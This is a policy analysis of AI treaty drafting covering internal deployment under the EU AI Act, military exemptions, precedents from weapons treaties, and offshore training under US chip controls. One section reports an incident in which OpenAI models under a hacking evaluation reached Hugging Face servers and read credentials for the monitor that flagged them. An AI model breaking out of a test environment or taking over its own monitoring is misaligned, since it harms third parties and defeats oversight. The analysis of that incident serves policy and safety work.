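Senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a separate bill to temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI. A definition that is slightly too broad does more harm in a pause than in a cap, because a pause leaves no permitted share for borderline work. If the definition is too narrow, developers can carry on while the public believes they have stopped.

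### Limb (b) and its annex

The revised limb (b) covers divided work and no longer depends on the purpose a developer states:

> (b) the deployment of **one or more AI systems that do a substantial part of the design of a more capable AI model**, without human approval **under Annex B**
>
> **Annex B**
>
> 1. Work on the same model by several systems or developers counts as one project if the developers are under common control or act on a shared plan. Developers who exchange unpublished work on a model within twelve months are presumed to share a plan unless they prove otherwise.
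> 2. An approval counts only if the person giving it has enough information and time to judge the design, and the authority to refuse it.
> 3. One approval may cover a programme of safety research if the developer files the programme's aims, methods, computation and end date before starting. The approval lapses if the programme's design or conduct is not reasonable for those aims.

The employee who approves a thousand design changes with one click no longer satisfies the clause, because nobody can judge that many changes in that time. Under paragraph 3, honest safety researchers who file a plan don't need a new approval for every model. But limb (b) still applies only to "deployment", and a developer could say that it hasn't deployed a system that never leaves its own laboratory.

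## Limiting exemptions for military, security and internal use

A developer may argue that an in-house system isn't "deployed" because it hasn't been released to customers. If that reading were accepted, limb (b) would miss most of the work it should cover, because developers use in-house systems to design new models. Annex B can prevent this by defining deployment as any use of a system, including use by its developer. Ordinary testing could continue, because limb (b) applies only to systems that do a substantial part of the design of a more capable model. This problem is harder to fix in the EU's AI Act, because its rules for models depend on the phrase "placing on the market".

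### Models that only their developer runs

The EU modelled its AI Act on product safety law, which mostly begins to apply when a company supplies a product to others. Article 2, reproduced in *Article 2 Scope* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Waiting until supply makes sense for toasters, which can't harm customers before then, but an AI model that never leaves its developer's computers can help to build the next model or break into other people's systems.

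The most capable models usually spend some time in-house first. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release. The commentary, revised in May 2026, also cites METR's estimate that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. It sets out an argument that the Act reaches many such models anyway:

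1. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that lets its staff in Paris use an internal system has therefore put that system into service.
2. A model can do little alone. To use it for research, a developer connects it to code, data and computers, which makes it part of an AI system.
3. Under recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service.

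The contrary reading starts from the wording of Article 2, where the legislators wrote "putting into service" for systems but not for models, presumably on purpose. A preamble can't override an article. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

Recital 97 leaves unclear whether internal use of the most capable models is exempt. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, a company has no duties for a model it uses in "purely internal processes" if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A regulator would cite the word "always" to argue that this includes internal use, while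 a developer would answer that no obligation is relevant until a model reaches the market.

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Using a model to design a company's next product might qualify, though the company could argue that it isn't yet providing that product to third parties. The Commission's view isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has not settled the question. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that AI they use only in-house falls outside the AI Act.

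Pistillo's reading gives the more sensible result, because otherwise the Act could cover an internal system that contains a narrow, weak model but not one that contains a powerful general model. The reading's weak point is its third step, which relies on a recital to extend duties that companies can be fined for neglecting.

Even if Pistillo is right, a developer can still invoke the Act's research exceptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo compares this with the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates laboratory science, done under controlled conditions and with less than one tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at products. By analogy, the exception would cover a small model that researchers train to have a particular fault so that they can study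 it, but not a model that improves the company's training methods.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and a curiosity-driven discovery can soon end up in a product. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. If internal use counts as putting a system into service, this exclusion ends when staff start using the system for their work.

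### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made the exemption for internal use a practical question. It involved two OpenAI models whose safeguards the company had reduced to test their hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident primarily to a "highly capable, internal-only research model". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the other model as GPT-5.6 Sol.

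According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. After the monitoring alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

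The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a model is placed on the market, and OpenAI never placed the research model on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. The harder case would be an incident involving only models that are used solely by their developer.

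The Commission told a journalist that a provider's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). This does not settle the dispute over which models fall within the Act's scope, because the duties apply only to models that do. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing.

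California's SB 53 is clearer because it mentions internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and must send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months (Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025)). SB 53's separate duty to report incidents is much narrower, which is why KQED concluded that OpenAI had nothing to report.

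A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could leave a similar gap. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced it on 23 July. Yet according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were taking a structured test when they escaped. A better exception for testing would stop applying once a model reached a computer that the testers had no permission to attack.

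### A wait before internal use

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would regulate internal use directly. After developing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This would give outsiders time to test the model first.

A developer could try to avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, much as successive rounds of fine-tuning can each stay below a percentage limit. The law should therefore compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, not with the one just before it.

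The wait should apply to every version of a model that staff can use, including unfinished ones. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of using several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during the last stage of training. If the rule covered only finished models, an unfinished version could do much of the design work before the wait began.

### Defence and national security

Governments usually ask for a defence exemption openly. In 2025 the Atlantic Council's *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* found that the broadest civil AI rules all exclude military uses.

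The EU's AI Act excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. Recital 24 gives the reasons. National security is the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaties, and public international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. The second reason is stronger for the use of weapons than for the training of models, because the law of armed conflict restricts whom a soldier may attack but not how large a model a defence ministry may train.

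The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence because the organisation's 1949 statute does. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

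SB 53 exempts a kind of risk rather than an actor. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", probably because the Constitution gives states little power to regulate federal operations. A company that sells to the Pentagon must still publish its safety framework, but it can leave the Pentagon's lawful use of its models out of its risk assessments.

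"National security" is a much looser term than "defence", and governments can apply it to energy supplies, migration or street protests. An article on Verfassungsblog argues that the AI Act's exception departs from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. The distinction matters because the Act covers ordinary policing, apart from the exceptions in its individual bans.

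### From the army to the police

Suppose a company develops software that finds people in drone footage, and an army buys it. Recital 24 explains what happens as the software moves:

| Use | Does the AI Act apply? | Who must ensure compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The army looks for enemy soldiers | No | Nobody |
| The army lends the software to the police for one weekend, to search for a suspect | Yes, even though the use is temporary | The police |
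| The company starts selling the same product to both armies and police forces | Yes, for the product | The company |
| Another army buys that product and uses it in combat | No, for that use | Nobody, for that use |

So the Act applies again as soon as someone uses the system for a purpose outside the exemption. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports an objection from Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi that this is too late, because by then regulators can't fully examine how the developer collected its data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards, which are mandatory in practice. Those standards may make a system reliable in combat, but they don't necessarily cover whether its training data would be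 lawful in civilian use.

The delay is a bigger problem for a training limit. A police force can bring borrowed software into compliance before using it, but nobody can require an advance licence for training that has already finished. Under the sample clause, a defence ministry could commission a model trained with 10^26 operations, label the project as defence, and give the weights to a favoured domestic company for commercial use. A drafter needs to require a separate licence for the move to civilian use, and require the ministry to keep training records that a civilian regulator can examine at that point.

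### "All lawful uses"

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department showed the weaknesses of limiting an exemption to lawful activity, as SB 53 does. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to replace those limits with permission for "all lawful uses", and Besliu reports that Anthropic resisted.

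The department said that it did not intend to do either, that the law and its own policies already governed both, and that a private supplier should not be able to veto military decisions. Anthropic said that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy commercial records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and an AI system can combine them into a detailed profile of almost anyone.

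The department has a fair point about accountability, because voters can replace a president but not a supplier's chief executive. But requiring use to be "lawful" restricts little when no law covers the use or the user can change the rules. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. A department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it. The department's lawyers also decide what the existing rules permit, often in secret.

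On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California provisionally blocked these measures. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither court decided what limits a military contract should contain.

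In the meantime, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, accepting use for all lawful purposes with a promise that its system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The promise would no longer restrict anything if the department dropped that policy and no law required human control.

A treaty drafter can limit an exemption by tying it to rules that the exempt party can't change alone. The Council of Europe's convention ties its national security exemption to international law. The drafter can also write the limits into the treaty, so that governments set them rather than a supplier.

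### Uranium for submarines

Nuclear inspection rules contain a more carefully written military exemption. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on nuclear explosives doesn't cover submarine reactors, so paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement with the IAEA lets a state withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine.

The state must notify the agency and promise not to use the uranium in explosives. They then agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. During that time, the state must keep the agency informed of the uranium's total quantity and composition. Inspections resume when the uranium returns to peaceful use. The agency doesn't approve the military activity or learn classified details about it.

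Australia and the IAEA began negotiating such an arrangement in 2023, when no state had yet completed one. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. British and American submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and a single reactor holds enough for several bombs. China argues that the transfer would itself spread weapons material and that all the IAEA's members should have a say. The AUKUS governments reply that the rules allow naval propulsion, that the reactors will arrive as welded units that never need refuelling, and that Australia will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel.

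These precautions are fairly convincing for Australia, which would have to disable a submarine and cut open its reactor to reach the uranium. The precedent is more worrying, because another state could invoke the same paragraph for fuel that it enriches itself, without a welded unit or a foreign supplier watching.

Paragraph 14 suspends inspections but leaves the ban on nuclear explosives in force. The sample clause goes much further by lifting the AI bans themselves. This is hard to justify, since an AI system that designs its successors without supervision is no safer in a defence ministry than in a company.

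The comparison is less exact because a model's weights can be copied, unlike the uranium in a submarine. A ministry can keep the weights and also give them to someone else. An AI treaty should therefore require governments to declare chips, which are easier to count than copies of weights. If a government declares 20,000 H100s for 180 days, other governments know that the project can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, or 31 times the limit in limb (a), but they learn nothing about the military task.

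### Ways to narrow an exemption

| Narrow it by | Example | How a government or company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Only the armed forces may use it | The army puts a company's engineers in uniform |
| Purpose | Only work "exclusively" for defence | A ministry invents a military use for a commercial model |
| Duration | It ends after twelve months | The government renews it every year without thinking |
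| Notification | Other parties learn the project's size and dates | The government declares one project and hides another |
| Independent review | Reviewers with security clearance examine the work | The government appoints reviewers who never object |

Limiting the exemption by actor is the least useful option here, because armed forces buy their most capable models from companies. If the exemption covered only soldiers, ministries would either ignore that limit or take over the companies' laboratories. The other four limits work better together than separately. Falsely claiming a military purpose is riskier if a reviewer reads the file, and renewal is less automatic if the government has to announce it to other parties.

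Governments can legitimately object to notification, since knowing the size of a military AI project would help an enemy. But nuclear powers told each other for decades how many missiles they had, because each wanted the other's figures. A government that refuses to declare even its chips is asking the other parties to accept an exemption without knowing its size.

The changes add a definition to Annex B and replace the last sentence of the clause:

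> **Annex B**
>
> 4. **"Deployment" means any use of a system, finished or not, including use by its developer.**
>
> **This Treaty applies to national defence. A Party may keep foreign inspectors away from work done exclusively for its armed forces if it follows Annex C.**
>
> **Annex C**
>
> 1. **Before the work begins, the Party tells the other Parties how many chips it will use and for how long, up to twelve months. It need not describe the military task. An extension requires a new notice with reasons.**
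> 2. **Reviewers who have security clearance and are independent of the armed forces check that the work has every licence and approval that this Treaty requires. They tell the other Parties whether it does.**
> 3. **The Party keeps complete records of the training and use of each model.**
> 4. **Nobody may use such a model, or a derivative model, for another purpose, even temporarily, until the licensing authority has examined those records and licensed that use.**

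The new text doesn't mention national security, so an intelligence agency that doesn't work for the armed forces gets no special treatment. Some governments will refuse to sign on those terms. They may accept a general rule more readily if the negotiators exclude a few named weapons from its definitions.

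## Recognising exclusions negotiated to protect particular weapons

A government that cannot get an exemption from a treaty may seek a less conspicuous exclusion by negotiating definitions that leave out a weapon it wants to keep. Using a weapon that the other parties agreed to exclude is not circumvention, so the time to challenge an exclusion is during negotiations.

### Five criteria for a lawful shell

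A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. They cover a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people who find them years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans munitions that release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kg each, according to the text published by the Parliament of Australia. The definition leaves out munitions for smoke, flares, electronic effects and air defence. Under Article 2(2)(c), it also leaves out a munition that meets all of these criteria:

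1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it finds no target.
5. Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if it fails to explode, for instance because a battery runs out.

Two artillery shells meet all five: the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS. Each releases two submunitions that scan the ground for vehicles. Three other weapons fail:

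| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Finds a single target? | Electronic safeguards? | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BONUS shell | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes | Both | Yes |
| American CBU-105 bomb | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes | Both | No |
| British shell with M85 bomblets | 49 | 0.3 kg | No | Neither | No |
| British CRV-7 rocket | 9 | 0.5 kg | No | Neither | No |

The limit on numbers has the clearest link to harm. A launcher that fired twelve American M26 rockets scattered 7,728 submunitions. If 10% failed, about 770 remained unexploded on the ground. Twelve BONUS shells release 24, so the same failure rate would leave two or three. But the limit applies to each munition, and a pod of nineteen CRV-7 rockets with nine bomblets each releases 171.

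The weight criterion stops the CRV-7 from qualifying on its number of submunitions alone. It is harder to defend on its own merits, because a heavy submunition that fails to explode is no safer than a light one. The third criterion reduces the area a weapon strikes, but it does not require the "target object" to be military. The last two deal with duds, and the word "electronic" rules out the M85's self-destruct mechanism, which used a burning fuse.

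Britain argued that this mechanism made the M85 acceptable. Tests had suggested a failure rate of about 1%, but after Israel fired M85s into Lebanon in 2006, Norwegian and British specialists examined the strike sites and estimated a rate of about 10%. This made it hard to argue for an exclusion based on test results or on self-destruction alone. Britain gave up both its weapons during the final negotiations in Dublin.

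The organisers had left a blank in the draft for exclusions, so governments that wanted one had to argue for it. Germany, France and Sweden, whose companies made the two surviving shells, argued that a few submunitions that seek out vehicles do not have the effects that made cluster munitions objectionable. Their case was plausible but, like Britain's, it rested mainly on design and testing.

Human Rights Watch found unexploded submunitions from a similar weapon, the CBU-105, in Yemen after Saudi-led air strikes in 2015, despite their electronic safeguards. This is a reason to doubt the fourth and fifth criteria, although the excluded shells carry only two submunitions each, so failures leave far fewer duds.

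Critics can fairly say that the negotiators wrote the exclusion to fit European products. The CBU-105 has the same kinds of sensors and safeguards as BONUS. Carrying 40 submunitions rather than two affects how much harm a weapon does, but it hardly matters whether each one weighs 3.4 kg or 4 kg.

The ban still had an effect despite the exclusion. By the end of 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Germany kept the SMArt 155 and supplied it to Ukraine in 2022. The treaty's limited membership is a much larger gap than the exclusion, since most of the cluster munitions used in that war came from countries outside the treaty.

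The treaty also states the exclusion's purpose, which is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. If a shell met the five criteria on paper but left many duds, a party could argue that it didn't qualify for the exclusion. Canada's version of the definition, published by the Department of Justice Canada, keeps the technical criteria but omits the purpose, so this argument would be harder to make under Canadian law.

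Some military powers outside the convention preferred a weaker agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. A draft from the United Nations (2010) moved the list of excluded weapons into a technical annex. By 2011 the negotiators were discussing a ban on cluster munitions made before 1980, with looser conditions for newer ones. A bomblet's date of manufacture is a better indication of who owns it than of whom it will injure. The talks failed that November.

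### Mines, white phosphorus and lasers

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off, but not anti-vehicle mines. Armies often fit anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tries to remove the mine. Under the convention, such a device does not turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel one.

This could have let a sensitive device kill anyone who brushed against it. The negotiators therefore defined an anti-handling device as one that activates when someone tampers with the mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it. Under this definition, the device can endanger a soldier trying to clear the mine but should not endanger a farmer who stumbles over it. The definition rests on that difference in harm, although the parties still disagree about some fuses, such as tripwires on anti-vehicle mines.

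The United States wanted a broader exclusion that would cover its weapons that scattered anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. It described the anti-personnel mines as anti-handling devices because they protected the anti-tank mines. The other negotiators rejected this, and the United States did not sign. Under the final text, an anti-handling device must be part of the mine it protects, or linked to it, attached to it or placed under it.

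The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons restricts their use near civilians. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, and leaves out those with incidental incendiary effects, such as smoke shells. White phosphorus burns through flesh and can reignite when a doctor removes the dressing, but armies use it to make smoke, so they can usually say that their shells fall outside the definition.

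American troops fired white phosphorus at insurgents in Fallujah in 2004 to drive them out of cover. In January 2009, Israeli shells containing it set fire to a UN compound in Gaza. These cases show that munitions designed to produce smoke can burn people as incendiary weapons do. They don't prove that the exclusion caused the harm, because neither country was then bound by the Protocol on Incendiary Weapons.

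The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers also depends on design, but its wording is better because a manufacturer can't escape the ban by adding a second use. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions. The ban doesn't cover accidental blinding by other lasers, such as rangefinders.

States gave up real products in this case. The United States cancelled a laser rifle in October 1995, the same month negotiators adopted the protocol. China had offered a blinding laser for sale that year and reportedly stopped making it around 2000. Armies kept their rangefinders and have since built lasers that burn drones. The ban may have succeeded partly because blinding lasers were never very useful, but states did not use the exclusion to bring them back under another name.

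### A test for a negotiator

When a delegation asks for an exclusion, a negotiator can write down the harm the treaty is meant to prevent, then compare a weapon just inside the proposed exclusion with one just outside it. If both would do similar harm, the exclusion merely describes a product that someone owns. The negotiator should also check how the weapon has performed in use, since the M85 failed ten times as often in Lebanon as it had in tests.

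| Exclusion | Weapon it leaves out | Similar weapon it doesn't | Does the line follow harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions | Shell with two target-seeking submunitions | Bomb with 40 | Mostly, but the weight limit is weak |
| Mines | Anti-vehicle mine that explodes if someone tries to remove it | One that explodes if someone walks into it | Yes |
| Incendiary weapons | White phosphorus shell for smoke | White phosphorus shell for burning people | No |
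| Blinding lasers | Rangefinder that might blind someone | Laser built to blind | Mostly |

Defenders of a product-based exclusion also argue that there would be no agreement without it. This is sometimes true, but the weapon's owner has an incentive to exaggerate how much it needs the exclusion. Britain gave up weapons it had said it needed, whereas the United States stayed out of the mine treaty. If a negotiator accepts the exclusion, it is safer to name the product, cover only existing stocks and set an end date. A general description such as "smoke munitions" also protects whatever companies invent later.

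### The definition of an autonomous weapon

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to open a path towards an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), most states had favoured a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

The negotiators are starting from a September text by a group of government experts under the CCW. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this could include sensors and software merely because they can feed information to a weapon. This breadth gives owners a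 reason to ask for exclusions.

More requests for exclusions are likely. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), expressly left room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Italy proposed postponing such exclusions to later negotiations, according to the United Nations' transcript of the final session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Several delegations proposed narrower wording during that session:

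- **"Designed to".** India wanted to cover systems designed to attack without human intervention, not all those that can. Ireland called this a loophole in the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting. It fails the test for the same reason as the smoke shell, because two identical drones could fall on different sides of the line if one manufacturer described its product as a surveillance system.
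- **"Positively identify".** South Africa proposed adding "positively" to make identification more certain. In a definition, the word could have the opposite effect, since a weapon that fires without being sure what it has found might escape the rules. Even plain "identify" had worried some participants, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* noted in its account of the draft.
- **"Lethal force".** South Korea, Greece and others wanted these words in the definition. Belgium objected, in the United Nations transcript of the next day, that they could exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" ones. The final text refers to loss of life, but a separate sub-paragraph is meant to keep in a lethal system that someone uses only to injure people or damage objects.
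- **Air and missile defence.** Czechia did not want the definition to cover these systems automatically. A system that only intercepts missiles is less likely to kill a bystander than one that hunts vehicles, so there is a difference in harm. But some air defence systems can also shoot down aircraft with people aboard, and the name covers both.

The experts rejected the first approach. Before they adopted the text, the Chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or "primary function", according to a United Nations transcript.

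They did accept one important exclusion. A system falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". This excludes a missile sent at one particular tank, but not a drone sent to find and destroy any tank in a valley, because the drone selects the tank. Norway gave a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road as an example of a specific group, but said that three enemy soldiers in different parts of a battlefield would not be one.

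This distinction reflects the risk of harm quite well at launch, but less well afterwards. If a drone waits six hours before attacking the convoy, ambulances may have joined it. Ireland made the general point that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. The Chair proposed requiring people to determine the moment of engagement too. Israel replied that what matters is who chose the target, not when the attack takes place. China objected that armies have had weapons triggered by their targets since the First World War, and that the change would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.

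China's objection is a good argument against requiring an exact moment, but it doesn't justify an unlimited delay. The Chair recorded what "specific group" means but did not say how long a choice of target stays valid. A drafter could have the exclusion lapse after a fixed time, or when the target leaves a stated area.

The exclusion also leaves out software that recommends targets for a person to approve. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, noted that an earlier draft would not cover such systems, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. If an officer approves a hundred recommendations in an hour, the risk to civilians may be close to the risk from a weapon that selects its own targets. A rule on how people approve targets would address this risk better than a wider definition of a weapon.

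Air defence may not need an exclusion. France pointed out that the definition only determines which systems the rules cover, and doesn't prohibit them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules based on harm. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks, because a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. A system that intercepts missiles could satisfy both rules and still be subject to testing and rules on human control. The experts' draft contained neither rule when the ICRC wrote its paper.

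### An exclusion for the sample clause

Suppose a government asks for "models for air and missile defence" to be left out of limb (a). A ministry could train a model that tracks missiles and also writes software, so the label would not separate harmless models from dangerous ones. An exclusion built like the one for cluster munitions would be safer:

> **Annex A**
>
> 8. **To exclude only models that cannot help to design more capable AI, "AI model" does not include a model that has all of these characteristics:**
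>    **(i) its developer trains it only on measurements of the physical world;**
>    **(ii) it produces only measurements or predictions of physical objects and conditions; and**
>    **(iii) the licensing authority, or reviewers under Annex C, have confirmed both points from the training plan and data before training begins.**

A model that only tracks missiles would qualify. So would one that forecasts the weather, although no defence ministry asked for that.

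## Reaching work moved to other countries

The repairs to the sample clause so far apply only to work that a Party permits "on its territory". A developer in a treaty state could rent 10,000 chips in another country, direct a training run from its own offices and argue that the training takes place where the chips are. To cover such training, a drafter needs a connecting factor other than territory, meaning a fact that links conduct to a state closely enough for that state to regulate it. The usual ones are a person's nationality, a company's ownership, the origin of the equipment and the place where the work has its effects.

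| Move | Useful connecting factor | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre abroad | Origin of the chips | Chips made without the regulating state's technology, or bought before the rule |
| Renting computers abroad and using them remotely | Nationality or headquarters of the customer | A customer who hides behind a reseller |
| Acting through a foreign subsidiary | Ownership | A company controlled through loans or contracts, or a parent that moves its headquarters |
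| Choosing a state outside the agreement | Place of effect, such as the market where the model is sold | A model used only in-house, or one whose weights anyone can download |

If the host country has joined the treaty, its territorial ban covers the first three moves. The other factors matter most when it hasn't joined or doesn't enforce the ban. The United States is one of the few states that can rely on the origin of chips, because most advanced AI chips depend on American technology.

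### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the requirement to buyers anywhere whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, so a Chinese developer could no longer avoid the rule by having a Singapore subsidiary buy the chips. But it could still rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to those controls, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

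Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their latest models in Southeast Asia by late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They typically leased data centres from non-Chinese owners. Offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet earlier export limits. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans.

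Some companies moved their data by hand. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* describes a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained models on restricted chips there.

Renting was circumvention, but it is less clear whether it used a loophole. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have closed the gap, but that May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. From then on the government was knowingly leaving the gap open, so the gap looked more like a deliberate exclusion than a loophole.

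| Reported conduct | Status under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent chips from non-Chinese owners abroad | Generally lawful until November 2026, unless the provider knew of a forbidden military use |
| Engineers take training data to chips in Malaysia | Probably lawful on the same terms, because the chips stayed where they were |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverts chips to China | Alleged; the company denies wrongdoing |
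| A Texas company exports or tries to export $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in 2024 and 2025 | Smuggling; the company and its owner pleaded guilty |

Megaspeed's case shows how hard it can be to tell lawful renting from smuggling. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes internal records, reviewed by Reuters, of US$13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. One entry is a $2.12 billion deposit from Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for 615 computing systems. The records don't identify who ultimately used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China, so they are consistent with lawful renting. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the records also include about $300 million in cloud agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian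 subsidiaries, so an inspector who read only one of these agreements would find a sister company listed as the customer.

Other evidence points towards smuggling. Two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Indonesian police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found server racks but no chips, as Soeriaatmadja (2026) reports in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*. The empty racks don't establish where the chips went.

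In November 2026 the United States put Apex and six Megaspeed companies on its Entity List, so exporters now need a licence to supply them with controlled technology. Officials cited a significant risk of diversion (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026)). The listings are judgments about risk, not convictions. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and denied any diversion (Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026)).

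### The American rules now

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to remote access. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

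"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At full rated speed, they would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations.

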